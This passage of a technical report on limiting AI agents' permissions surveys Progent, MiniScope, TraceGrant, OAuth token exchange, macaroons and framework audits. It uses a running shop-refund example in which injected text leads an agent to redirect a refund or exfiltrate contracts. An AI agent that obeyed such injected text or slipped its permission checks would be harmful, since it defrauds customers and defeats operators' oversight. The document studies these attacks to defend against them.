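| GPT-5.4 | 8% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 15% / 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% / 2% | 9% / 3% | 13% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 20% / 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 2% | 2% / 4% | 10% / 7% |

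On the hardest set, even the best model allowed one in ten unsuitable tools, giving the agent access to tools it didn't need. The matcher can also stall a task by blocking a tool the agent needs. If it blocked update_customer, for example, the customer's next parcel would go to the old address.

Real error rates could well be higher. When a label was disputed, the researchers kept the example only if all five human annotators agreed on it, which removed many borderline tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also helped filter the ASTRA examples, which may partly explain why they made the fewest wrong approvals there.

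The tests also stop at the first tool call. In the full design, the model that describes the task may also read earlier tool results, so text in a ticket could change the system's description of what Dana wants. None of the reported error rates measures that risk. El Helou and colleagues conclude that such checks are not yet enough on their own for high-stakes work.

*CAPMAS* (2026) predicts permissions from the user's request alone, without the ticket. A small trained model compares the request with descriptions of 3,176 tools and selects at most ten. Its selection was right for about 91 per cent of requests on average and took 17 milliseconds. That is fast enough to run before every task, but the system still needs a way to correct wrong selections.

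### A model as judge, with a measure of doubt

Fleming and colleagues replace the fixed database with a model that writes a policy for each new task. The agent submits its goal, and the judge receives it together with a list of tools, a risk score for each tool and some standing principles, such as preferring read-only access. It returns three things: the permission set Π, a combined risk score *R*, and an uncertainty *v* between 0 and 1. A simple version of *R* is the highest score of any tool in Π. The system asks a person to review the policy if

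*R > θ_risk  or  v > θ_uncertainty*

where the two θ values are limits that the company sets. Otherwise it issues the permissions automatically.

Two examples apply the rule with limits of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the first, a security agent's task is to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement. The firewall tool has a risk score of 9.5 and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75, so a human analyst reviews the plan before the agent receives access for about ten minutes. In the second, an agent's task is to count new sales leads and post the total to a chat channel. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so no person is involved. Fleming and colleagues chose these numbers as illustrations and report no experiment.

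The design relies on the risk scores and the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty. To obtain that estimate, Fleming and colleagues suggest running the judge several times, or asking several models, and measuring how far the answers differ. This can reveal tasks that confuse the judge. It is much less useful against deception, because a persuasive false statement may produce the same wrong policy on every run, making the measured uncertainty low. They list manipulation of the judge among the risks but leave defences against it to later work.

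Another weakness is that the risk score belongs to the tool, so Dana's refund would get the same score whether it was for 40 dollars or 4,000. If that score were high, every refund would go to a reviewer, and if it were low, risk would never trigger a review, even for a very large refund. To distinguish them, the shop would have to score the tool and its arguments together.

A designer who adopts this approach should let ordinary code calculate *R*, since finding the largest number in a list doesn't require a language model. Fleming and colleagues suggest storing automatic approvals to save time on identical requests, but a single mistaken approval would then apply to every later copy.

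### Rules that can only narrow without approval

Progent also has a model write the policy, but it gives ordinary code the final decision on each call and on each change to the policy. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. For Dana's task, the first policy might include these rules, written here in simplified form:

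```
allow read_ticket   when ticket_id == "T-4812"
allow read_order    when order_id == "O-9931"
allow issue_refund  when order_id == "O-9931" and amount <= 40
```

A model writes this policy from the user's request and the list of tools. As the agent works, tool results may call for changes, which Progent handles in steps:

1. A model decides whether the latest call could require an update. It sees the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result cannot affect this decision.
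2. If an update may be necessary, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, compares the two policies.
4. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval.

With Allowed(*P*) as the set of calls that policy *P* permits, the test for an automatic change from *P* to *P′* is

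*Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P)*

Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement, which means that the set of permitted calls can shrink between approvals but never grow. In their tests on AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had earlier warned that hostile text in a tool result could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver now catches such a change, but a company that automatically approves every expansion gives up this protection.

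The guarantee limits the size of the permitted set but doesn't ensure that the set contains the right calls. The refund rule above allows refunds to any account. After the agent reads the order, the model should narrow the policy by requiring that the refund go to the account that paid. But if the model follows the attached message and requires the thief's account instead, that also narrows the policy, so Progent would apply the change without human approval, and the agent could then send the refund only to the thief.

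The shop can avoid this by having code fill in the destination from the order record, or by leaving out the refund rule until the account is known. Adding the rule later counts as an expansion, so Dana would have to approve it. Replacing the correct account in the rule with another also counts as an expansion, because the new account was not allowed before.

Progent lets a company add permanent rules, which the system evaluates before the task's policy. If a permanent rule explicitly allows a call, the system never checks the task's policy. A shop that wrote "allow refunds up to 50 dollars" would therefore let Dana's agent refund up to 50 dollars on any order, whatever her task. The shop should instead write "forbid refunds above 50 dollars", which sets the ceiling and leaves all other calls subject to the task's policy.

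Shi and colleagues trust the user's request and the person who approves policy expansions. An ambiguous request can produce an initial policy that is too broad, and a careless approval can make a good policy too broad. In either case, the solver enforces the overly broad policy as written.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

MiniScope takes the choice of permissions away from the model and treats it as a problem in optimisation. Zhu and colleagues start from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish. Each scope covers a group of tool calls, and they rank a scope as more sensitive if it covers more calls. The process is:

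1. The agent, which MiniScope does not trust, submits a plan listing the tools it intends to call.
2. A solver finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in the plan.
3. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope that they haven't already granted.
4. Code checks each later call against the approved scopes. The agent never receives the user's credentials.

Suppose the shop's system offered one scope for reading orders, one for reading tickets and a third for full access to the support desk. A plan that only reads order O-9931 and ticket T-4812 would receive the two reading scopes, even though full access would also allow both reads. When Zhu and colleagues ran their solver on connectors already in use, it found six that held more permissions than they needed.

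The method treats the scope definitions, the services' code and the user's answers as trusted. It treats the plan as untrusted but cannot independently recognise a bad one. If the attached message leads the agent to include an unnecessary step, the solver calculates the smallest permission for that step too, and only the user can refuse it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, people may well start approving requests without reading them.

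Scopes are also broad. A scope for issuing refunds would allow refunds to the thief's account as well as the customer's. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not directly prevent misuse within a scope, so Dana's shop would still need the conditions on order, amount and destination.

A task can also have more than one smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies cases in which either of two permissions is enough for a task and neither contains the other. Suppose Dana's agent could find the paying account either in the order, which also lists what the customer bought, or in the customer's payment profile, which also lists their other cards. MiniScope's solver would choose the permission it rates as less sensitive, based on the number of calls each scope covers. That number is a poor guide to whether a customer would rather reveal their purchases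 or their cards, so the shop should make the choice.

### Whether a model may write the rules

Mellafe Zuvic objects to any design in which a model helps set its own limits, arguing that the check is circular because the same injected text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule for judging it. An attacker's message that changes the account in a proposed payment still cannot change a list that an operator keeps where no model can write. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bars model output from every stage of policy, including offline drafting before any task begins, and requires the rules to stay fixed during a conversation.

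Zhu and colleagues share some of this distrust. A designer can instruct a model to follow the principle of least privilege, but nothing guarantees that the model will interpret the instruction correctly each time. When the team asked models to choose permissions, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases and open-source models in only 20 to 34 per cent. Training can help. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a trained model gave three subtasks narrower access than the untrained version did, and the overall task still succeeded. But one case is weak evidence of reliability, and training doesn't remove the circularity.

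Supporters of model-written rules reply that an attacker's text can't corrupt the rules if the model writes them before it reads anything from outside. Progent writes its first policy this way. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does the same, limiting a coding agent's permissions for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available. Shi and colleagues found that Progent's first policy alone, with later updates switched off, cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent.

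TraceGrant, by Liao and colleagues, adds a second safeguard: code must check the model's draft before it takes effect. The model sees only the user's request and a fixed list of tools, and writes a contract in four parts. For Dana's task, the contract might contain:

| Part | What it specifies | Dana's task |
|---|---|---|
| MAY | permitted effects and their limits | one refund of up to 40 dollars on O-9931, one change of delivery address |
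| MUST | required steps and their order | read the order before the refund, read the ticket before the address change |
| BIND | the source of each authority-bearing argument | destination from the paying account on O-9931 |
| VERIFY | what must be true afterwards | the refund went through with the authorised order, amount and account |

The code then checks five things: that the contract refers to real tools and correct types, that the steps can be completed in order without a circular dependency, that every authority-bearing argument has a permitted source, that the limits are consistent, and that each effect has a visible test of completion. A contract with no source for the refund account would fail, but one for order O-9913 could pass all five checks because the code cannot independently check which order Dana meant.

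Liao and colleagues therefore tested how well the contracts matched what users had asked for. They generated one for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Two independent annotators had prepared reference contracts without seeing the generated ones. The first wrote each reference from the request, the tool definitions, the benchmark's official sequence of calls and its test for success, and the second verified it against the same material. The comparison gave this result:

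| Generated contract compared with the reference | Number |
|---|---|
| no material deviation | 86 |
| different form, same effect | 6 |
| too strict | 5 |
| too permissive | 0 |

This is good evidence that a model can translate ordinary requests without adding authority, but it doesn't prove that the error never happens. Even if the 97 tasks were a random sample of real work, a true error rate of 3 per cent would still produce no errors about one time in twenty. All 97 contracts also passed the five code checks, so the test doesn't show how well those checks would catch a bad contract.

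The result also depends on the references, and a contract that matches its reference can still be unsafe. In the rent-payment attack described earlier, the contract required no proof for the recipient, and the attacker used this gap to redirect the payment. The rent task comes from the same benchmark, yet the comparison found no contract that was too permissive. The annotators may have left the same gap in their reference, or the model may have written a different contract during the attack.

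Compiling early answers Mellafe Zuvic's objection for text that arrives after the request, but not for text inside the request, such as a complaint that Dana pasted in. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could contain a request for wider permissions than the user intended, and that even an honest request can be ambiguous. Early compilation also doesn't protect against a model with a hidden flaw from its training, a threat that Mellafe Zuvic explicitly includes.

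For Dana's task, the shop can avoid the dispute by having her enter the order number and amount in a form. Code can then apply the operator's refund rule, so no model has to interpret her request. A model becomes useful when people describe varied tasks in their own words. It can then draft the permissions, provided that the operator's fixed prohibitions still apply and the user sees the recipient, amount and object before the draft takes effect.

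### Choosing the plan first

All these methods can calculate exact permissions for a plan that the agent should never have chosen, so Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. Their example of the report and the outside analysis service illustrates this.

They propose that the system first collect plans that would do the job well enough, and then look for one that satisfies

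*Required(plan) ⊆ Grant*

where Required(plan) is the set of permissions that the plan needs and Grant is the set that the user has already given. If several plans qualify, the system can compare how much access and disclosure each involves, what it costs and how much work it leaves to the user. If none does, it can ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the task.

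Suppose Dana's shop added a fifth tool, export_customer, which returns a customer's whole file. The agent could find the paying account by exporting the file or by reading order O-9931. Given only the export plan, MiniScope would correctly determine that the agent needs permission to export, and Dana might approve it. A system that compared both plans with her grant would choose to read the order and would not need to ask her for approval.

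Agents do not reliably make this choice themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. The paper attributes this partly to a lack of information, because most systems enforce permissions only when the agent acts and don't show it how much access each tool gives while it plans. The shop could mark export_customer as more sensitive than read_order in the tool list, but the agent might still ignore the label. Leaving export_customer out of the list for refund tasks would prevent the agent from choosing it.

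Sometimes neither of two plans is clearly better. Dana's agent could check that the new address exists by searching the shop's records of past deliveries, but that would expose other customers' details to the agent. It could instead send the address to an outside checking service, but that would disclose one customer's address to another company. Zhou and Zhang suggest that in such cases the system present the adequate plans with their trade-offs. A support clerk should not have to weigh these on every ticket, so the shop would do better to decide once and write its choice into the rules for that type of task.

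## Passing authority to services and other agents

The permissions that code derives from Dana's record exist only inside the shop's runtime. A payment service issues the refund after receiving a request and a credential, which is a token or key that proves the caller may use the service. If that credential allows every refund, the service will pay any refund that passes or bypasses the runtime's checks. The shop must therefore decide whose identity the agent presents to other systems and which of the record's limits to include in the credential.

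### Whose identity the agent uses

The quickest arrangement is to let the agent log in as Dana. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* described this kind of credential sharing as common, both with passwords and with agents that run under a person's account on their own computer. An agent logged in as Dana can reach everything she can, and other systems cannot tell its actions from hers. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that investigators may be able to see from a log that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent was using it.

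A shared service account gives every user the account's full rights, as described earlier, and its log doesn't show for whom the agent acted.

The third option gives the agent its own identity and attaches the identity of the person who made the request. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would attach a person's identity only when the agent works for an individual rather than the whole company. An agent that sorts incoming tickets works across all customers and not for any one employee, so it runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes an engineer's servers carries the engineer's identity alongside its own. It can do only what both the agent and the engineer are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

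Dana's agent is doing a task for her, so it should carry her identity. If the shop also ran an agent overnight to sort tickets, no clerk's permissions would limit that agent, so its own permissions would have to exclude refunds.

Customers' own agents are harder to identify. NIST notes that a company has little control over the identity of an agent a customer brings, and may mistake the agent for a person if the customer has shared a password with it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, is working on agent credentials that link to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

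### The overlap between user and agent

An agent that acts on Dana's behalf should have only the permissions that she and the agent both hold. Suppose the shop has assigned these:

| Permission | Dana | Agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| read tickets and orders | yes | yes | yes |
| change a delivery address | yes | yes | yes |
| refund any order | up to 50 dollars | up to 45 dollars | up to 45 dollars |
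| export a customer's file | yes | no | no |
| merge duplicate tickets | no | yes | no |

For a permission with a numerical limit, the overlap takes the lower number. The task then narrows the result further:

*Effective = User ∩ Agent ∩ Task*

For Dana's request, this leaves permission to read T-4812 and O-9931, change one delivery address, and refund up to 40 dollars on O-9931 to the account used to pay.

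Each set prevents a different mistake. Without the user's set, a trainee with no right to issue refunds could have the agent issue them. Without the agent's set, a hidden message could lead the agent to export customer files because Dana is allowed to. Without the task's set, the agent could refund up to 45 dollars on any order in the shop.

If an agent holds both Dana's login and its own account, and can present whichever one a service accepts, it has the union of their permissions rather than the intersection. It can export files as Dana and merge tickets as itself. To limit the agent to the intersection, a component outside the model has to calculate it and issue one credential for the result.

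Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, describes a system that calculates the most authority an agent can have for a whole task before the task starts. The system takes the permissions shared by an approved task template, the user and the agent service, then applies the data owner's rules. The agent can ask for less access, but broader access requires a newly authorised task.

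### Requesting a token for the refund

Two Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standards cover most of what the shop needs. OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) exchanges existing tokens for a new one that can identify both Dana and the agent. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) describe the permitted action in more detail than a scope such as "refunds:write" can.

For Dana's refund, the exchange would run as follows:

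1. Dana logs in, and the runtime receives a token that identifies her. The agent's program has a separate token of its own.
2. Code reads O-9931 and fills in the paying account.
3. The runtime sends both tokens to an authorisation server, the component that issues credentials, and specifies the service and the exact refund.
4. The authorisation server validates the tokens, decides under the shop's rules whether this agent may act for Dana, and compares the refund with the permissions they both hold.
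5. The server issues a short-lived token for that refund.
6. The runtime attaches the token to the call, and the payment service compares the call with the token before it pays.

The invented request in step 3 might look like this, with line breaks added and the encoding left out:

```
grant_type           = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token        = (Dana's token)
subject_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
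actor_token          = (the agent's token)
actor_token_type     = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience             = payment-service
authorization_details =
  [{
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "actions": ["refund"],
    "identifier": "O-9931",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "40.00" },
    "destination": "AC-20417763",
    "max_uses": 1
  }]
```

The first six lines come from Token Exchange and the rest from Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). RFC 9396 requires a type for each entry and suggests common fields such as `actions` and `identifier`. The shop has to define the `shop_refund` type itself, including the last three fields and their meanings. It also has to confirm that its authorisation server accepts both standards in one request.

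The server's new token could contain these claims, which are statements that the server signs:

```json
{
  "sub": "S-214",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1793638800,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "actions": ["refund"],
    "identifier": "O-9931",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "40.00" },
    "destination": "AC-20417763",
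    "max_uses": 1
  }]
}
```

Here `sub` is Dana's staff number, `act` identifies the agent acting for her, `aud` is the service that may accept the token, and `exp` is the token's expiry time in seconds since 1970. If the runtime left out the agent's token, the server might return one that identifies only Dana. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation. The agent's requests would then be indistinguishable from Dana's, as they are when the agent logs in as her.

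Neither standard specifies what Dana may delegate. As Vuppala writes in Biometric Update, the organisation has to decide that and the receiving system has to enforce it. A payment service that validated the signature but ignored `authorization_details` would still pay the thief. The service also has to count how many times the shop has used the token, or `max_uses` has no effect.

Anyone who steals an ordinary bearer token can use it, because the service requires no other proof. DPoP (RFC 9449) ties a token to a cryptographic key and requires a fresh proof from that key with each request. Silverlock cautions that the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, so it would not reveal that a program had changed the refund account in transit. The runtime therefore has to freeze the request it checked and send exactly that one. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines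 on protecting tokens from misuse.

The model never needs access to any of these tokens. A proxy program between the agent and the service can obtain a token and attach it to the outgoing call. Thakker recommends this but warns in Help Net Security that a proxy which attaches credentials to every request is a confused deputy. The proxy must identify the calling agent and check which destinations that agent may reach. It also should not forward the user's original token, because someone could steal the token from any service that receives it.

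### How restrictions get lost

A company can record a permission correctly, issue a valid credential and still allow something the user never approved. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The stored policy specifies both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential whose only permission is "send mail". If the agent tries to send a different document to Bob, the mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and sends the document. Stricter validation would not prevent this, because the credential omits the limits on what the agent can send and to whom.

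Zhou and Zhang state the condition for avoiding this as

*α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧*

*P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is everything the company uses to implement it, including credentials and enforcement rules. *E(M(P))* is the set of effects the implementation allows. The function *α* translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, and *⟦P⟧* is the set of effects the policy permits. In words, every effect the implementation allows must be one that the policy permits. An implementation may block some permitted actions, which prevents some useful work but doesn't exceed the user's grant.

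For Dana, *P* permits one refund of up to 40 dollars on O-9931 to the paying account. If *M(P)* is a token with the scope "refunds:write" and no other check, the agent can also send 50 dollars to the account in the attached message, so *E(M(P))* includes an action outside *⟦P⟧*. The shop can bring *E(M(P))* back within *⟦P⟧* by putting the amount, order and account into the token, provided that the payment service reads them. It can also check all three in the runtime before the request leaves, but this works only if the agent cannot reach the payment service by another route.

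The translation *α* can be wrong. Suppose the payment service identifies payments by transaction number rather than by the shop's order number. If O-9931 involved one transaction for the goods and another for express delivery, a rule that treats either number as "the payment for O-9931" could refund the wrong one. Zhou and Zhang say that a program can check their condition if the policy and the tools' effects are in a suitably limited formal language, the translation never leaves out a resource that a call could touch, and no side channel bypasses the controls. Few business tools come with descriptions good enough for this check.

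The proposed effect contracts list the data a tool may read or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. A contract becomes outdated when the tool changes. For example, if a tool that reads tickets started sending their text to an outside translation service, its name and arguments would stay the same, but the old approval would no longer cover what it does.

### Delegating to other agents

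Suppose Dana's agent passes the refund to a separate payments agent. If it hands over a token for the whole task, the payments agent can also change the customer's address. The payments agent should instead receive an attenuated token, which carries reduced authority that later holders can narrow further but never widen.

Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, achieve this with a chain of signatures. The issuer has a secret key *K* and signs an identifier. Each added restriction, called a caveat, produces a new signature from the previous one:

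*s₀ = HMAC(K, id)*

*sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)*

HMAC produces a short code from a key and a message, and nobody can feasibly calculate the key from the code. The token contains the identifier, all the caveats *c₁* to *cₙ* and only the last signature, *sₙ*. The service that checks the token has *K*, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with *sₙ*.

If *c₁* is "order O-9931" and *c₂* is "at most 40 dollars", the agent can add *c₃*, "expires in five minutes", without contacting the issuer. The payments agent cannot remove *c₂* because it does not have the earlier signature *s₁*. It could add "at most 4,000 dollars", but the service requires every caveat to hold, so the limit would remain 40 dollars.

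The alternative is to ask a central server for a new token at every handover. This takes an extra call, but the server can tie the new token to the receiving agent and refuse the handover if someone has withdrawn the original grant.

Attenuation protects the shop only if the payments agent has to use the token it receives. Many specialist agents have their own standing credentials, as the finance agent in the invoice path did. A read-only caveat on the incoming request would not have stopped that payment if the finance agent could still pay with its own credential. The payment service should therefore refuse any call from the payments agent that lacks a token issued for a particular task.

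RFC 8693 can record a chain of handovers by nesting one `act` claim inside another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The outer entry is the current actor. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on that actor and the token's main claims, and treat the inner entries as information only. The chain helps an investigator trace how the request reached the payment service, but it doesn't narrow the payments agent's authority. A single chain also can't describe every arrangement. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation between agents can branch and merge, as it would if two agents each supplied part of a request to a third.

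A designer can also limit how many times agents may pass authority on. The shop could give its token a depth of one and have the authorisation server subtract one at each exchange, so that the payments agent cannot pass authority to another agent. This limit keeps the chain short enough to review, but it does not stop Dana's agent from passing the same refund to two payments agents, which is a problem of limits shared between agents.

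Someone may also need to withdraw authority while agents are working. If Dana learns that the customer has already received a refund, she should be able to cancel the task, and every token that came from it should stop working. Short token lifetimes help a little because the authorisation server can refuse to renew a token, but an agent can keep using a ten-minute token until it expires unless the service checks whether the grant is still valid. Withdrawing authority is harder when an agent serves several tasks. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that withdraws a single link in the delegation graph and leaves a shared agent's access in place as long as another valid path leads to it. With VERA, if Dana cancels her task, the payments agent can continue with refunds that other clerks requested.

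The effect of withdrawing authority depends on how far the work has gone. Zhou and Zhang observe that withdrawal can block a future read but not erase data the agent has already stored. Nor can anyone recall information that a recipient already has. Once the runtime has submitted a refund request, only the payment service can stop it, even if the agent's token is cancelled.

### How four common systems handle delegation

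Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how much of this protection agent developers get by default. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes and asked whether the agent would still stay within its delegated authority. They derived eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injection that gains permissions beyond the task, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

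Their methods differed from system to system. For LangGraph, a framework for building agents, they ran a real workflow but replaced the model with a script that proposed forbidden calls. For two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. For the Model Context Protocol, they read the authorisation specification of 28 July 2026. They recorded this coverage:

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | Model Context Protocol |
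|---|---|---|
| authority traces back to a person's grant | no | partly |
| each handover can only narrow authority | no | no |
| a token works only for its holder | no | partly |
| credentials are short-lived | no | yes |
| keys rotate automatically | no | partly |
| revocation takes effect promptly | no | partly |
| a tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | no | no |
| code outside the model enforces access | no | partly |

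The three frameworks had no default protection against any of the four threats. The protocol offered partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three. The frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems, and developers can add the missing controls, which makes the gaps less serious. But developers who add nothing have none of these controls. In a separate audit, Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, but examined checks on individual calls instead of delegation.

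The protocol's ratings are less certain. In a second comparison, of nine standards against the same eight requirements, Dantuluri and Sundi mark its key rotation and revocation as absent and its logging as partly covered. In both comparisons, it is rated as not narrowing authority at each handover. None of the nine standards met all eight requirements. Token Exchange records who delegated to whom but only partly narrows authority, while macaroons do both but only partly tie a token to its holder.

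Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, but with an unrestricted token it could perform all 8,100. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

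These results show that the parts work together and run fast. They are weaker evidence of how the broker would handle real attacks, because the test included no live model and did not connect it to any of the frameworks. The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 follows almost directly from issuing tokens for one or two actions. An attacker who could present the victim's program identity could also use a stolen token, so the design depends on how well the company verifies which program is calling. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for governing agents, and they have not released the broker's code.

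The broker also limits an agent only by tool and resource, so the shop would have to add caveats for the account and amount of Dana's refund.

### The state of the standards

The Model Context Protocol now bases authorisation for web connections on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in 2026. An agent must request a token for one server, so any other server should refuse it. Silverlock points out that the specification doesn't define permissions for individual tools or arguments. A token for the shop's refund server could therefore allow any refund unless the server or the runtime adds its own check.

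Practice lags behind the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers. More than 40 per cent offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Token Exchange and Rich Authorization Requests are finished standards, but the newer work on agents is unfinished. NIST lists several proposals that build on existing protocols. Transaction Tokens would carry details of an authorisation along a chain of calls, so that each service would receive the original limits. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) concerns how programs identify themselves to one another. AAuth, a draft by Hardt that reached its ninth version in July 2026, comes closest to a task record. According to Silverlock, it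 gives each running agent its own identity and covers tool permissions, audit and an optional description of the agent's mission.

NIST is still at the stage of principles and demonstrations. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), to ask which standards exist and how they would need to change for agents. The center received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors published ten principles, based partly on those responses, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

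Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Every agent should have its own identity that a company can trace to whoever launched the agent, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A component separate from the agent's reasoning should decide what the agent may do. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example designs. Until then, a company that wants tokens as narrow as Dana's has to define much of their content itself.

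### Leaving the decision to downstream services

In August 2026, AWS described a way to enforce users' access limits with services that many companies already run. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* gives the example of sales and finance staff who use the same agent. Sales staff may see contracts and pricing, and finance staff may see invoices and payment records.

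1. An employee logs in, and the identity system adds their department to a token.
2. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, validates the token before the request reaches the agent.
3. When the agent looks something up, the runtime passes the employee's details on to the service that holds the data.
4. That service applies its own rules. The database returns only the department's records, and Salesforce, which stores customer accounts, applies its usual sharing rules for that employee.

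A salesperson who persuaded the agent to fetch finance records would get nothing, because the database controls access and the conversation does not affect its decision. AWS concludes that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". This holds only where the service itself refuses the request. For document collections, the example relies on a filter in the application, and AWS recommends separate collections with their own access policies for stricter isolation. In its wider guidance, AWS also caps what each agent's role can do, in addition to the limits set by the user's permissions.

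The design assumes one user per request, which does not fit an agent in a shared chat channel. Silverlock imagines an agent that summarises a discussion using revenue figures only one member may see, then gets a question from another member. Answering from the summary would leak the figures, but using only what every member may see would make the agent less useful to all of them. Saved answers are also a risk, because the agent can reuse them without querying the database that would have refused the second member. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this problem end to end.

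An agent can misuse its user's permissions even when it serves only one user. A hidden instruction in a contract could lead a salesperson's agent to collect every other contract the salesperson is allowed to see and email them all to a stranger. Each lookup would be within the salesperson's permissions, and so would the email if the salesperson is allowed to write to outside addresses.

Dana's refund has the same weakness if the shop lets clerks refund to any account, because her own permissions then allow a refund to the thief's account. The payment service would refuse that refund if it enforced the token for O-9931, which specifies the right account. Many services can't accept such details and can check only who the user is. For those services, the shop has to check each call against the task record before sending it.

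## Checking each call before it runs

When Dana's agent proposes a refund, the runtime has to compare the values in the call with the permissions from her record. Many agent systems only check that the tool is on the agent's list and that the arguments have the right types before running the function.

### Tool exposure and per-call authorisation

Mellafe Zuvic separates two controls that developers often treat as one. Tool exposure, which some papers call capability gating, determines which tools an agent can see and call. Per-call authorisation determines whether a specific call, with its argument values, is allowed at that moment for the current user and task.

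Limiting which tools an agent sees is worthwhile, because it can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* adds that an agent with hundreds of tools in view is more likely to choose the wrong one. But Dana's task needs issue_refund, and once the agent has that tool, limiting which tools it sees doesn't prevent it from sending a refund to the thief instead of the customer.

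*ToolFence* measures the difference by switching off the checks on argument values and leaving the rest of its framework running. On a test set that mixes injected tool results with poisoned memories, this raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. The share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack rose only from 44.3 to 45.0 per cent, so the checks had blocked almost no useful work.

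The same researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls and tested them against increasingly specific permissions. Permissions that specified only the tool let through 89 per cent of them. Adding the source of each argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to under 2 per cent. None of the 227 legitimate calls was blocked at any level. Most of the drop came from the last two conditions, but the researchers had themselves added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the set, so the figures don't show how much each condition would matter in practice.

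### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic traced the public code from the model's proposed call to the running function, looking for a check on the call's argument values that fails closed, refusing the call whenever it cannot reach a decision. All three toolkits limit which tools an agent can use, but none has such a check by default.

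LangChain and LangGraph look up the function by name, usually validate the shape of the arguments, and run it. A developer can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call. A developer can also add a human approval step, which is not included by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model receives a "not found" result and the framework raises no security event, even when an agent is guessing at tool names.

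Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of actions and relies on a restricted key to limit the operations it can perform on a Stripe account. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop with real LangChain tools and fed in a fixed model output containing a call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and a companion demonstration reproduced the result in LlamaIndex.

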